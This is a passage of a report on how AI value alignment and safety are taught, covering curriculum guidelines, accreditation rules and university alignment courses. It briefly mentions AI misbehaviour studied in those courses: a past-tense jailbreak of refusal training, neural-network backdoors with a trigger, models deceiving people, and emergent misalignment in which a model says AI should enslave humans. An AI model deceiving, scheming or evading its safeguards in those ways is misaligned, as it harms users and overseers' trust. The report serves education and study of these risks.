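Researchers have collected syllabuses on a larger scale to study ethics teaching, but not value alignment specifically. In *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* (2020), Casey Fiesler, Natalie Garrett and Nathan Beard listed 202 university courses on technology ethics and analysed the contents of the 115 for which they had syllabuses. In a second 2020 paper, *More Than "If Time Allows"*, they examined 31 standalone AI ethics courses at 22 American universities, along with the ethics topics in 20 technical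 AI and machine learning courses at 12 universities.

Both papers came out shortly before the fourth edition, so they describe teaching that it couldn't have influenced. They are a useful record of what instructors meant by ethics at the time, but they can't be used to estimate how often introductory AI courses cover value alignment. Most of the courses they studied were ethics courses, whose students don't represent those taking introductory AI. The second paper's title does match what some of the newer schedules suggest, that ethics is at risk of being cut when it is left for whatever time remains.

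### The limits of a syllabus as evidence

Syllabuses can contain gaps and mistakes. The syllabus Georgia Tech posted still had blanks for the teaching assistants' names, and it lists each exam as worth 15% in one place and 20% in another. The University of Wisconsin-Madison assigns section 16.9 for linear regression and support vector machines. The other section numbers on the visible part of its schedule fit the US version of the fourth edition, but chapter 16 of that version is about decisions and ends at 16.7. The number is probably a typo, but a researcher who counted assigned pages by computer would still record the nonexistent section as a reading.

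Public course pages also omit much of what students read. Georgia Tech and UC Davis both promise further readings on Canvas, where instructors usually restrict materials to enrolled students, and those readings could include an article on alignment. Public pages show even less of what lecturers say in class. A lecturer who tells the story of King Midas while explaining rewards has taught part of Russell and Norvig's argument, but the schedule may list the session only as "MDPs II".

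An exam question asking why Robbie should check with Harriet before booking the hotel would be better evidence about whether a course teaches value alignment than a listed textbook or a missing lecture, because an instructor is unlikely to set that question without having taught the answer.

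## What curriculum guidelines and degree programmes require

Whether an introductory AI course covers value alignment depends largely on who teaches it that term. A degree-wide requirement could change this and also reach students who never take an AI elective. Professional societies write curriculum guidelines that American computer science departments are free to ignore, while an accreditor sets criteria that departments must meet if they want its approval. The AI part of the current guidelines doesn't mention alignment, and the current accreditation criteria for computer science don't mention AI.

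### How CS2023 works

According to ACM's *Executive Summary* (2024), the current guidelines, CS2023, come from a joint task force of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). New guidelines come out about once a decade. Eaton and Epstein, in *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum*, say that research universities, liberal arts colleges and community colleges use them worldwide, but Muzny and colleagues found no record of a university applying them to its curriculum as a whole. Both can be true if departments use only parts of the guidelines when they revise individual courses.

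The task force divides computer science into 17 knowledge areas, one of which is AI. ACM's *Introduction to Knowledge Model* (2024) explains how the task force sorts the topics in each area. Every computer science graduate must know the CS Core topics, which take an estimated 270 hours of class time. KA (knowledge area) Core topics are for departments that want to go deeper into an area, and departments can choose which areas. Non-core topics are optional.

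The 2013 guidelines had 308 core hours, but departments could leave out a fifth of the topics in a group that took up 143 of those hours, so the real minimum was about 279 hours. The task force therefore cut the minimum only slightly, even though it says it kept the CS Core as small as possible.

CS2023 assigns AI 12 of its 270 core hours, or 4.4%. Machine learning takes four and "applications and societal impact" takes three, while search, knowledge representation and fundamental issues share the other five. Planning, robotics, language processing and four other units have no core hours. ACM assumes that a course has about 40 hours of class time, so the AI core would fill less than a third of one course, and a department could also spread it over several. A department can therefore follow CS2023 without requiring an introductory AI course.

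### What CS2023 includes about objectives

ACM's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the 22-page part of CS2023 that lists the AI topics, doesn't contain the words "alignment" or "safety". It does list several closely related topics, and the table gives their status.

| Topic in the AI area | Status |
|---|---|
| Underspecified or ill-posed problems | CS Core |
| Unintended consequences, listed with bias in machine learning | CS Core |
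| Human autonomy and oversight, listed with regulations and legal requirements | CS Core |
| Goal-based and utility-based agents | CS Core |
| Objective functions in machine learning | KA Core |
| Preferences and utility functions | Non-core |
| Learning from demonstration and inverse reinforcement learning | Non-core |
| Human oversight and control of robots | Non-core |

The most relevant core topic is how to deal with underspecified problems. Suppose a hospital asks for a program that predicts which patients will come back. A good student will ask whether "come back" means within a week or within a year, and whether planned visits count. This exercise teaches students to notice that an objective is incomplete, which is half of Russell and Norvig's argument. It also teaches them to complete the objective and then optimise it, as a designer does in the standard model.

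Human oversight gets very little time. The three core hours on applications and societal impact have to cover one application of AI in depth, an overview of image generators and language models, and an overview of AI's effects on society. That last overview has six headings, including fairness, privacy and sustainability. If an instructor gave each part an hour and divided the last hour equally among the headings, the one covering human autonomy and oversight, along with regulations and the law, would get ten minutes. But the ethics topics refer instructors to a separate knowledge area, Society, Ethics, and the Profession, so some students will spend longer on these subjects elsewhere.

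Students who meet the mathematics requirements of the AI area know expected value and Bayes' theorem, so they could follow the deference result, but CS2023 gives their instructors no particular reason to teach it.

Peter Norvig was one of the eight members of the committee that wrote the AI area, three years after the fourth edition came out, so the committee almost certainly knew the argument about objectives. It more likely left the argument out because it had twelve hours to allocate and favoured topics that most departments already teach.

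A reviewer also asked the committee for new units, including one on AI ethics and societal impact. In ACM's *AI Beta Revision Report* (2023), the committee replied that existing units already covered most of these subjects and that ethics should run through all topics. The final text gives the example of a class that uses decision trees to plan land use and then assesses the social and environmental effects. This approach is probably better than a separate ethics lecture in the last week, but an instructor who is running late can easily skip the discussion.

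### What ABET requires

ABET, the accreditor, has more power over departments than ACM, but its ethics requirements are general. Its *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025), which apply to reviews in 2026–27, require graduates to be able to "make informed judgments in computing practice based on legal and ethical principles". The curriculum must also cover the effects of computing on individuals, organisations and society.

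ABET specifies these topics without prescribing courses or minimum hours. A department has to document and assess whether its students achieve the ethical outcome, so it can't ignore the subject. But it could probably satisfy both requirements with a lecture on software licences and a data protection exercise in the final-year project.

ABET's additional criteria for computer science degrees list algorithms, programming languages, operating systems and several other subjects, but not AI. CSAB, ABET's lead society for these criteria, considered requiring "substantial coverage" of AI, but its board voted against going ahead on 1 February 2025 after reviewing public comments. The same set of changes would have added software engineering, graphics, human-computer interaction and sustainable computing, so the vote suggests that adding any subject is hard, but doesn't show that anyone objected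 to AI in particular.

ABET may soon require every accredited computing degree to cover the responsible use of AI. CSAB (2026) reports that ABET's computing commission approved a proposal for this requirement in July 2026. The proposal is open for comment for a year, and ABET will take final action in autumn 2027. The change would reach ordinary computer science students, but a department could interpret "responsible use" as telling students to disclose when a chatbot wrote their code.

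Degrees with AI or machine learning in the title will probably have their own criteria before then. The draft that ABET published for comment in October 2025 required at least 42 credit hours of coursework that included seven fundamental topics, one of which was "Ethics and responsible AI". According to CSAB (2026), the commission approved the criteria in July 2026 and the final vote is due on 6 November. If they pass, the criteria would take effect in autumn 2027.

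### Required courses in AI degrees

A whole degree in AI has much more room for alignment than CS2023's twelve hours. Muzny and colleagues used two search services to find the web pages of American computer science departments, and a language model, DeepSeek, to pick out the relevant pages and extract the course requirements. About a third of the links DeepSeek first identified were wrong, so people corrected them, and the researchers checked every programme's label by hand. They found 73 AI majors, 89 minors and 118 concentrations, which are specialisms within another degree. Three months earlier, at the end of January 2026, they had found 62 majors.

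Muzny and colleagues could find complete requirements for 66 of the majors and 87 of the minors. They report that 25 of these majors (37.9%) and 21 of these minors (24.1%) require a course on AI ethics or responsible AI, while 92% of the majors require a general AI course and 77% require machine learning. Students in most of these majors can therefore graduate without a separate ethics course, although some will discuss ethics in other classes.

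Muzny and colleagues sorted the courses into thirteen categories, none of them for safety or alignment. They would have counted a compulsory safety course either with ethics or under "miscellaneous AI", so their figures can't show whether any major requires one. The 37.9% figure doesn't measure alignment teaching either.

AI degrees also had few students until recently. Muzny and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Index, an annual Stanford report, which identified 19 American universities offering a bachelor's degree in AI as of 2023, with 104 graduates. The 2026 edition reports that more students are earning AI-related degrees, with particularly large increases at master's level. Even if every AI major required a course on alignment, the course would mostly reach students who had already chosen to study AI.

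An AI degree can require fewer AI courses than applicants might expect. He, Pang and Lam (2024) compared AI majors at eight leading Chinese and American universities and found that AI courses made up 21% to 41% of the required courses.

### From a guideline to a lesson

Researchers have little evidence on how far guidelines change teaching. Muzny and colleagues mention one study, in which Xia, Li and Cheng (2026) counted words and grouped courses with similar names, and found that existing AI courses fit CS2023 well. But a course can share most of its vocabulary with the guidelines and still leave out the three hours on societal impact.

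For *AI Ethics Education in India*, Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi (2025) collected 3,395 computing syllabuses from the country's top 100 engineering institutions, as they stood in June 2025. Only 75 (2.21%) had any substantive AI ethics content, although the researchers note that CS2023 treats the subject as a core requirement. About 60% of those 75 courses covered AI ethics in a single session, another 20% covered it in two, and 7% were entirely about it.

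AI safety and robustness came up in twelve of the 75 courses (16%), or about one in every 280 syllabuses collected. This category includes safe reinforcement learning and adversarial robustness, which means resistance to inputs designed to fool a system. Another eight courses dealt with concerns specific to generative AI, such as misinformation and value misalignment.

The 2.21% understates how available the teaching is, because the 3,395 syllabuses cover computing in general, including subjects like databases where AI ethics wouldn't be expected, and a student needs only one course that covers it. It is more significant that the 75 courses came from just 22 universities. Mittal and colleagues also warn that their sample isn't representative and probably favours instructors who are comfortable publishing their materials. The survey can't test whether CS2023 works, since Indian universities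 don't have to follow it and the guidelines were still new in June 2025. It does show that a topic can be core in an international guideline and still get only about an hour in most of the syllabuses that mention it.

### Whether alignment should be compulsory

Electives on alignment mostly attract students who already care about it, but many of the people who go on to write reward functions and choose training data don't. CS2023 requires every student to learn about overfitting, where a program fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. This is presumably because people who don't know about overfitting build bad systems. The same reasoning applies to badly written objectives, which students can easily produce in a first reinforcement learning assignment.

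The usual objection is that degrees are full, so an hour on alignment would have to replace an hour on something else. The failed proposal of 2025 shows how many other subjects are also candidates for inclusion. Muzny and colleagues also cite Holland-Minkley and colleagues (2025), who argue that no single model curriculum can suit the variety of liberal arts colleges. How much this matters depends on the size of the requirement. A 40-hour course would equal 15% of the CS Core, which is far too much to ask of every department, but one hour would be less than 0.4%.

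Alignment material may also date quickly. ACM's *Gamma Version Revision Report* (2023) records that in October 2023 a reviewer called the draft CS2023 AI curriculum "very archaic" because it had too little deep learning. The committee labelled its examples of language models, ChatGPT and Bard, "as of 2023". Rules also change slowly. ABET's criteria for AI degrees will have taken about two years to go from publication for comment to taking effect, so a rule that named particular training methods would probably be out of date by the time departments had to follow it. The argument that a written objective may leave out something people want has dated much less, since Norbert Wiener was already making it in 1960.

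Finding teachers would be difficult too. Of the 569 institutions that Muzny and colleagues examined, 118 produce fewer than 25 computer science graduates a year. ABET expects teaching staff to be competent and current in their discipline, and a department that small may have nobody who follows alignment research and no money to hire someone. This is a good reason not to require a separate course everywhere, but a weaker reason not to require a single session, because an instructor who already teaches expected utility can learn the hotel example in an afternoon.

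Some instructors would also object to being made to teach a contested position. But a department could require students to find the fault in an objective without requiring them to accept that machines should be uncertain about their goals.

These objections are strong against a compulsory alignment course, but much weaker against an assessed hour or two within courses students already have to take. However, the rule would have to name alignment. In the Indian syllabuses that covered AI ethics, privacy and data governance came up in 42% of courses and safety in 16%, so a department told only to teach "responsible AI" could easily comply without mentioning AI systems' objectives.

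## Alignment and safety courses at universities since 2018

Students who want more than an hour or two on value alignment need a course mainly about AI alignment or AI safety. Berkeley offered one in 2016, but such courses stayed rare until autumn 2023. Universities have scheduled at least thirteen since then, most of them for graduate students who already know machine learning. Instructors teach mainly from research papers, and the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig seems to have had little direct influence on the courses.

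### The first courses

*Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) lists three Berkeley graduate courses among the training that Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI offers its students. Russell and Anca Dragan taught Human-Compatible AI in spring 2016. In autumn 2018 Russell and Andrew Critch taught Safety and Control for Artificial General Intelligence. Artificial general intelligence usually means a single system that can do most kinds of intellectual work. Critch had accepted a post as the centre's first research scientist in March 2018, according to *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. In spring 2020 Russell taught Foundations for Beneficial AI with two philosophers and an economist. Its main subject was how to make decisions on behalf of many people.

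Russell says these courses drew students into the centre's work. Jaime Fisac, for example, became interested through the 2016 course and was a professor at Princeton by 2020. Russell was describing his own centre's achievements, so his report is more reliable on who taught the courses and when than on how much they changed students' minds.

Two other American universities ran courses with "AI Safety" in the title in spring 2018. Chad DeChant opened Columbia's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy* with Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and spent four classes on it. He then devoted much of the term to regulation, unemployment, biased algorithms and autonomous weapons. For a class on technical safety research scheduled for 19 March, students read *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the 2016 paper on assistance games.

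Dorsa Sadigh invited a speaker each week to *CS 521*, her 2018 course at Stanford. Most of the talks were about self-driving cars, attacks on machine learning systems, or ways to prove that a robot will stay within safe limits. Only Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, spoke mainly about learning what people want. He warned that reinforcement learning might make machines very good at pursuing simple objectives such as profit without making people any better at working out what they want. Students could earn credit by attending six talks, so they could pass without hearing Christiano's.

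Philosophers also taught the subject. LaCroix gave a seminar on it at the University of Toronto in May and June 2021, under nearly the same title as his later book.

### The growth since autumn 2023

Hazan's *Teaching* lists his Princeton seminar, COS 597Q, for autumn 2023. On its course page, *AI Safety & Alignment*, he asked what existential and social risks modern AI systems pose and whether current safeguards are sufficient. The University of Toronto's *Past Courses* lists Roger Grosse's AI Alignment course for winter 2024, as one of a series on topics in machine learning. Students completed two written homework assignments, a paper presentation and a final project (University of Toronto, 2024).

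Grosse believed this was the fifth time anyone had taught alignment as a regular course at a major university, and that all but one of the others had started in the previous six months. His count was probably too low, since Berkeley's three courses, LaCroix's seminar and Hazan's make five before his own, and counting Columbia's and Stanford's would make seven. He may have left out philosophy seminars, or courses that covered alignment among many other topics. Even the higher count is fewer than ten courses in eight years.

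The number of courses then rose quickly. *Beyond Prompting: AI Safety Education in the Generative AI Era*, a survey and course report by Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026), includes among its university examples Stanford's CS120, a student-led introduction to AI safety at Berkeley, and Carnegie Mellon's 15-783 on trustworthy AI. The Shibaura Institute of Technology in Tokyo, where Tan and Kamioka work, ran a seven-week course in 2024. New courses in autumn 2025 included Harvard's *CS 2881R*, UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* and Oxford's five-day *AI Safety and Alignment*. UMass's *CS 690S*, a course at IIT Kharagpur and the University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* followed in 2026.

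Boaz Barak's teaching on AI safety at Harvard grew from one lecture into a full course. *Thoughts on AI safety* (2023) describes a three-hour lecture he gave on the subject in his course on the foundations of deep learning. By autumn 2025 he had a separate course of thirteen lectures, and in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) he told students that they would have to submit a "Homework Zero" to apply for a seat. The full course covers far more, but the single lecture may have reached some students who took the deep learning course for other reasons and would never have applied to study safety.

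MIT students could also apply for Barak's course, through an agreement between the universities. Undergraduates also took the graduate-level course. Chooi, Siwek and Wang, who wrote up the first class, were two Harvard undergraduates and an MIT senior. Chooi was already helping to run Harvard's student AI safety group. MIT has a similar group, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). Its eight-week reading group, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), requires no work outside its weekly meetings.

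Several other universities list dedicated courses without a clear starting date. Singapore Management University offers *AI Safety* to undergraduates, and the University of Hong Kong offers *CCAI9003 Artificial Intelligence* in its general-education programme. The University of Utah's *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment* covers how machines can learn human intentions and preferences. Northwestern's *COMP_SCI 496*, open to doctoral students and to others with permission, applies the theory of voting and collective choice to reinforcement learning from human feedback.

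The table gives the main courses in order of date.

| Term | Course | Department or programme | Level and prerequisites | Format and credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2016 | Berkeley, CS 294-125 | Computer science | Graduate | Not given |
| Spring 2018 | Columbia, COMS W3995 | Computer science | One advanced course in AI or a related field | Two 75-minute classes a week |
| Spring 2018 | Stanford, CS 521 | Computer science | None listed | Weekly talk, with credit for attendance |
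| Autumn 2018 | Berkeley, CS 294-149 | Computer science | Graduate | Not given |
| Spring 2020 | Berkeley, CS 294-166 | Computer science, with philosophy and economics | Graduate | Not given |
| May–June 2021 | Toronto, PHL455 (LaCroix) | Philosophy | Not given | Two three-hour online classes a week |
| Autumn 2023 | Princeton, COS 597Q | Computer science | Graduate and undergraduate | Seminar with student presentations |
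| Winter 2024 | University of Toronto, CSC2547 | Computer science | Graduate | One class a week of up to three hours |
| 2024 | Berkeley, student-led course | Run by students | Undergraduate | Readings and two or three small projects |
| 2024 | Shibaura Institute of Technology | Science and engineering | Graduate, with exchange undergraduates admitted | Seven sessions of 3.5 hours; 35 enrolled |
| Autumn 2024 | Stanford, CS120 | Computer science | Undergraduate | Two classes a week, with quizzes and a project |
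| Spring 2025 | Princeton, COS 598A | Computer science | Graduate | Weekly seminar with debates and a project |
| 2025 | Carnegie Mellon, 15-783 | Computer science | Graduate | Lectures, assignments and projects |
| Autumn 2025 | Harvard, CS 2881R | Computer science | Graduate; machine learning, proofs, probability and Python | Thirteen lectures with student experiments |
| Autumn 2025 | UC San Diego, DSC 291 | Data science | Not given | Two 80-minute classes a week |
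| October 2025 | Oxford, AI Safety and Alignment | Doctoral training centre | Machine learning, probability and Python | Five days of lectures, labs and guest talks |
| Spring 2026 | UMass, CS 690S | Computer science | No formal prerequisites; graduate machine learning strongly recommended | 3 credits; two 75-minute classes a week |
| Spring 2026 | IIT Kharagpur, AI safety course | Computer science and engineering | Not given | Three hours a week, with two exams |
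| Summer 2026 | University of Tübingen, AI Safety | Machine learning | Master's; deep learning or similar helpful | 6 credit points; weekly lecture and exercises |
| Undated | SMU, CS427 | Computer science | Undergraduate | 1 course unit |
| Undated | HKU, CCAI9003 | Philosophy, for the general-education programme | None listed | 24 hours of lectures and 12 of tutorials |

About half of these courses are for graduate students, and only four are specifically for undergraduates. The more technical courses usually require or recommend a background in machine learning. A student who had studied only search, logic and planning in AI would therefore struggle to get into Harvard's course, although Russell and Norvig had search and planning in mind when they wrote about fixed objectives.

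Any Oxford student could attend the twelve hours of morning lectures, but Oxford reserved the twelve hours of afternoon labs for doctoral students in its AIMS programme. Only those doctoral students had an assessment, a 1,500-word report on one way alignment can fail.

Cambridge and the universities of mainland China are missing from the table, but this doesn't show that they have no such courses.

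### What three of the courses teach

The content of these courses varies widely with their audience. For example, Stanford's CS120 is for undergraduates, Princeton's COS 598A is for researchers, and HKU's course is for students in any field.

Max Lamparth's 2024 course at Stanford began with an introduction and an optional revision class, then spent week two on reward functions and how to encode human preferences. A guest covered the alignment of language models in week three. Week four included attacks that make AI systems fail, and weeks five and seven covered *interpretability*, the study of what a model is doing internally and why it gives a particular output. In week six, guests spoke about alignment with more than one set of values and about testing AI systems. Later classes covered governance, whether an intelligent system wants anything, and the habit of treating AI systems as people.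 The final class was on *scalable oversight*, or ways for people to supervise systems whose work they can't easily check.

Students took a weekly quiz and did a final project worth a third of the grade. The project could be an experiment, a literature review or a set of policy recommendations. Another tenth of the grade depended on how well they reviewed two classmates' projects. The choice of project made the course easier for students who weren't strong programmers, but it also let students finish the course without testing an objective on a real model.

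In Princeton's *COS 598A* (2025), Peter Henderson covered attacks on models before the question of what objectives to give them. The suggested papers for his second meeting included one on whether a model trained to refuse harmful requests still refuses when the request is put in the past tense. A student who studies this failure learns that a safeguard can be easy to get round, but doesn't have to ask who decided what the model should refuse, or whether they decided well. The class took up those questions over the next two weeks, asking on 12 February how to specify the right rewards, and on 19 February how to supervise models at scale and whose values to use.

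Henderson ran much of the seminar as a debate. A student had eight minutes to present a paper, then two classmates argued for accepting it and two argued against, as if reviewing it for a conference. The audience scored the paper before and after the debate. There were usually two debates a week, each on one or two papers, so the class can have debated at most four of the eighteen papers listed for 12 February in depth. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* was on the list, but students may not have chosen it.

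The seminar then covered interpretability, monitoring, groups of interacting AI systems, testing, legal liability and economic effects. Students worked in teams of two or three on a research project that counted for half the grade. Each team first had to write a short grant proposal that stated a hypothesis and explained why it was worth testing.

The philosopher S. D. Goldstein teaches HKU's course. The university lists eleven required readings but no weekly timetable. Several readings are about catastrophic risk, and three report experiments in which language models deceived people or otherwise worked against them. Others cover moral uncertainty and how to combine different people's judgements when training a model on human feedback. The coursework includes case analyses, a design proposal and a reflective journal, but no programming.

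The next table groups each course's classes or readings by main subject, judged by their titles. This grouping is rough, and some classes could fit in two rows.

| Main subject | Stanford CS120, 19 classes | Princeton COS 598A, 11 meetings to 16 April | HKU, 11 required readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives, human values and oversight | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Robustness, security and testing | 3 | 3 | 0 |
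| Interpretability | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Society and governance | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Introductions, general risks and mixed subjects | 7 | 3 | 6 |

Objectives and values take up about 18% to 27% of each safety and alignment course, far more than in any introductory course. The technical courses give at least as much time to robustness, security and interpretability combined, while HKU assigns no reading mainly about any of these three topics.

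All three courses cover human preferences as a source of objectives, and how people's preferences conflict. Russell and Norvig raise this disagreement in their first chapter without resolving it, while the courses treat it as a technical topic with its own papers. For example, if 60% of a chatbot's raters want blunt answers and 40% want gentle ones, training it with a single reward model might make it blunt with everyone. Students can compare that result with the results of combining the ratings in other ways.

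UMass gives much more time to objectives. In its course description, it contrasts the usual assumption in machine learning, that somebody supplies the objective, with the difficulty of specifying or learning one. About 14 of the 24 teaching sessions on Scott Niekum's schedule were on objectives, preferences or oversight, including three on versions of inverse reinforcement learning. The class began with *behaviour cloning*, which trains a machine to copy what a person does, and its limitations. A robot that copies someone walking round a wet patch on the floor may keep walking round it after the floor has dried. Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to infer the reason for the detour, here to avoid slipping. Students who took this course would know the mathematics behind Russell and Norvig's proposal better than most readers of the textbook.

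SMU's description of its undergraduate course doesn't mention alignment. Students learn to attack AI systems, hide backdoors in neural networks, find out whether a person's data was in a training set, and measure bias. A *backdoor* is a hidden trigger, such as a small yellow square that makes a network read any road sign as a speed limit. This is useful safety training, but in these attacks everyone already agrees on what the system should have done. A student who chose the course for its title, hoping to study value alignment, could learn very little about that subject.

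IIT Kharagpur's course listing uses the word "alignment" often, but mostly for training methods. Its seventeen topics include "training time alignment" and "decoding time alignment", along with model merging and watermarking. The topic on the "hardness of alignment" and the last one, on the "AI alignment paradox", may cover the argument about objectives, but the titles alone don't show whether they do.

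Harvard's thirteen lectures included one on model specifications, which are documents in which a developer sets out how its models should behave, and one on content policies, with Ziad Reslan of OpenAI as the guest. The course therefore presented the question of what a machine should do partly as one for companies to answer in writing. Eight of the ten guest lecturers on the schedule came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Barak also works at OpenAI, which he disclosed on the course page as a possible conflict of interest. Such guests know how developers train current models, which few academics can observe directly, but students might hear less about whether companies should choose the objectives.

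### The influence of the fourth edition

Russell wrote in his 2020 report that the new edition of the textbook "ensures that current and future generations of AI students understand" the importance of thinking about AI's risks. If that were happening, one would expect dedicated courses to use the book, since their instructors already agree that the subject matters.

The available reading lists don't include the textbook. UMass states, "There will be no textbook." Stanford's course mainly uses technical research papers, and so do Princeton's and Harvard's, along with some blog posts and reports. Northwestern uses papers from 2023 onwards. HKU assigns a twenty-page chapter that Russell published in 2022, "Human-compatible artificial intelligence". His argument is compulsory reading there for students who may never have written a program. At Princeton, it was one option among many for students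 training to do AI research.

These courses probably use research papers mainly for practical reasons. The fourth edition gives value alignment little space, and it came out before most of the research the courses cover. An instructor who wants to teach jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training) has to use other sources. Graduate seminars also tend to use research papers whatever the subject.

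A student might have read Russell and Norvig in an earlier course, which would be an indirect influence. This could have happened at Columbia in 2018, where an AI course was one way to meet the prerequisite. The prerequisite for the newer courses is mostly machine learning or deep learning instead, and students can learn both without the textbook.

The timing doesn't suggest that the book led to the courses either. It came out in April 2020, and the table lists only LaCroix's seminar between then and autumn 2023. The first of the new courses began within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This is only a correlation, but new courses usually take months to plan and approve, so the timing fits ChatGPT as the cause much better than a book that had been out for over three years.

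Russell's research had more influence on these courses than his textbook did. DeChant assigned *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* at Columbia two years before the textbook's fourth edition came out, and the paper was still on Princeton's list in 2025. Harvard listed *Inverse Reward Design*, another paper Russell co-wrote, as a resource for its class on scheming, reward hacking and deception. UMass had a session called "Cooperation and Corrigibility" (a *corrigible* machine lets people correct it). An undated schedule from Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college, has a day on "Provably beneficial AI", which is Russell's phrase. Each instructor could have drawn directly on the research that the textbook summarises.

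The ideas also spread through people. Fisac, who had taken Russell's 2016 course, was Henderson's guest for the class on monitoring and control in March 2025. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who led the paper on assistance games, was due to join MIT as a professor in 2021. A research centre can shape courses for decades by training future professors, even if none of them assigns the director's textbook.

Online curricula from outside universities are another source of course material. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* credits Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals* with having "filled a huge hole" in safety education, and argues that newcomers make little progress when simply given a list of posts and papers. MAIA's reading group has nearly the same name as Ngo's course and covers many of the topics in its field, starting with machine learning and moving on to outer and inner alignment.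 The evidence that credit-bearing courses draw on these curricula is weaker. Princeton and Harvard assign online essays and blog posts by safety researchers, but neither copies an entire online curriculum. Henderson uses debates and Barak uses student experiments to help students learn from a long reading list.

### Gaps in the record

Course pages show what instructors planned to teach, and some of the plans were unfinished. Tübingen's page had no syllabus, and a note on it read "More details to follow". Stanford listed a guest lecture in week nine without a speaker or topic, and Harvard hadn't settled the experiments for several of its later classes. Almost none of the pages give enrolment, so readers usually can't tell whether a course had ten students or two hundred.

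Surveys can introduce errors. Tan and colleagues write that Princeton's COS 597Q included coding projects in which students replicated or extended technical papers, but they rate its technical practice as "Limited" in their summary table. They also cite the course as 2024, although Hazan dates it to autumn 2023. Their survey, which they call illustrative, is useful for courses whose own pages are hard to find, but a count based on it would contain the same mistakes.

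A single listing doesn't show that a university still teaches the subject. Berkeley's three courses had different numbers, titles and teaching teams, so they look more like separate experiments than one recurring course. Toronto's list of Grosse's past courses includes alignment only once, in winter 2024, and shows him teaching neural networks the following winter. Many of the others are also special-topics courses, which usually depend on one interested professor and may end when that person moves on. The SMU and HKU courses are in their universities' regular catalogues, so they should be easier to continue under a different teacher.

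The count also depends on how the subject is defined. A safety centre at Stanford lists courses on building "safe, robust, and trustworthy AI systems", including feedback control design and state estimation, which engineers use, for instance, to work out a drone's position from noisy sensors. Counting every course on such a list would add a good deal of long-established engineering, and much of the apparent growth since 2023 would disappear. A count limited to courses that spend most of their time on human objectives would include few besides those at UMass, Utah, and Northwestern and the Toronto philosophy seminar.

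Missing course pages probably make the growth look steeper than it was. Universities take down old course sites, and some instructors post everything behind a login, so a seminar from 2019 is harder to find than one from 2025. But Grosse was looking for similar courses at the time, when fewer pages had disappeared, and he knew of only four.

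## What instructors report from their alignment and safety courses

A few instructors have written about how their courses went, and some have surveyed their students. Harvard's CS 2881R is the best documented. Its students filled in an official evaluation, and both Boaz Barak, who taught it, and his head teaching fellow published accounts of the course.

### Harvard's course

In autumn 2025, 274 people filled in an interest form for the course, which had room for about a quarter of them. The teaching fellow counts 69 students, while Harvard counts 65. Homework Zero, the application task that Barak set in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, was due on 4 August, a month before the first lecture. Applicants had to replicate a result on *emergent misalignment*, in which a language model trained on a narrow kind of bad data starts to behave badly in unrelated areas. Chooi and colleagues give the example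 of a model that learns to write insecure code and then says that AI should enslave humans. The staff chose students by homework score, interest and background.

Students disagreed about how much they had needed the mathematics and machine learning that Harvard required. One wrote that the course "doesn't use any real math", while another thought students needed strong programming and mathematics to understand the readings properly. Of the 32 who rated the course's difficulty, 27 called it moderate or easier.

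The main coursework in Harvard's CS 2881 was two projects. In the first, students reproduced one of five published results and added a small change. The teaching fellow liked this format because staff can check a reproduced graph quickly, and because the change stops students from simply running a coding assistant on the original program. The second project was a research paper of five to ten pages with a poster. The page of final projects, *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025), includes one group's study of how a model can pick up another model's hidden trait, such as a liking for owls, from lists of numbers that seem unrelated to it.

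Students also presented small experiments in class. In the first week, Valerio Pepe tried to produce the opposite of emergent misalignment. He trained a small language model on answers to 6,000 bioethics questions, then tested it on environmental policy. Its alignment score was 82.4, compared with 77.6 for the version without this training. But another copy of the same small model marked the answers, and it probably isn't a very reliable judge of environmental ethics. Pepe defined a good answer using four standard principles of bioethics, so the exercise involved choosing an objective as well as engineering.

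Barak had worried that students wouldn't have time for these experiments, but partway through the term he wrote in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that they were going well. He said even failed attempts were worth presenting because researchers usually hear only about the successes. He also liked the online reading discussions, which showed him what confused people. An exercise in which groups wrote rules for a model's behaviour ran so long that he had to move that week's experiment to the next lecture and postpone the material on catastrophic risks until 16 October. He also feared that students learned less when the class became too philosophical.

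The teaching fellow's main regret was starting the final projects in early November, about a month before they were due. Students also complained about the late start, and several said they hadn't known how staff would mark the projects. The teaching fellow also doubted that the course would have worked as well for undergraduates in general, since staff often gave loose instructions and relied on students wanting to learn.

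In the official evaluation, students gave the course an average overall rating of 4.43 out of 5, against 3.99 for the department, though only 35 of the 65 students gave a rating (Harvard, 2025). Feedback on students' work scored 3.59, slightly below the department's average. One student pointed out that with more than 150 pages of reading, people start to skim. Barak also tends to get good ratings for other subjects, so students may partly have been rating the teacher. His 2023 course on theoretical computer science scored 4.31, against a department average of 4.08 (Harvard, 2024).

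Eighteen of the 32 students who answered a question about their plans said the course had affected those plans quite a bit or very much. One student now thought AI safety was the world's most important problem. Another took some risks of misalignment more seriously but still expected the harms to be mundane, such as scams and lost jobs. The evaluation didn't test what the students had learned.

### The objection that the instructor works at OpenAI

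Barak's part-time job on OpenAI's alignment team and his mostly corporate guest list could lead students to treat AI companies' account of the problem as the whole subject. One student complained in the evaluation that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel" although much of it is speculative. The student wanted more time to challenge the guests and thought putting nearly every class on YouTube discouraged controversial discussion.

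Barak returned to this conflict of interest in his mid-term account. He said he was trying to get a range of speakers, but people at OpenAI accepted more often, and he had a better idea of which of them would suit the course. He listed seven confirmed guests from elsewhere and wrote that he wasn't yet sure how well he was handling the problem. On the course page, he said he would count it as a success if his students went to work on safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors.

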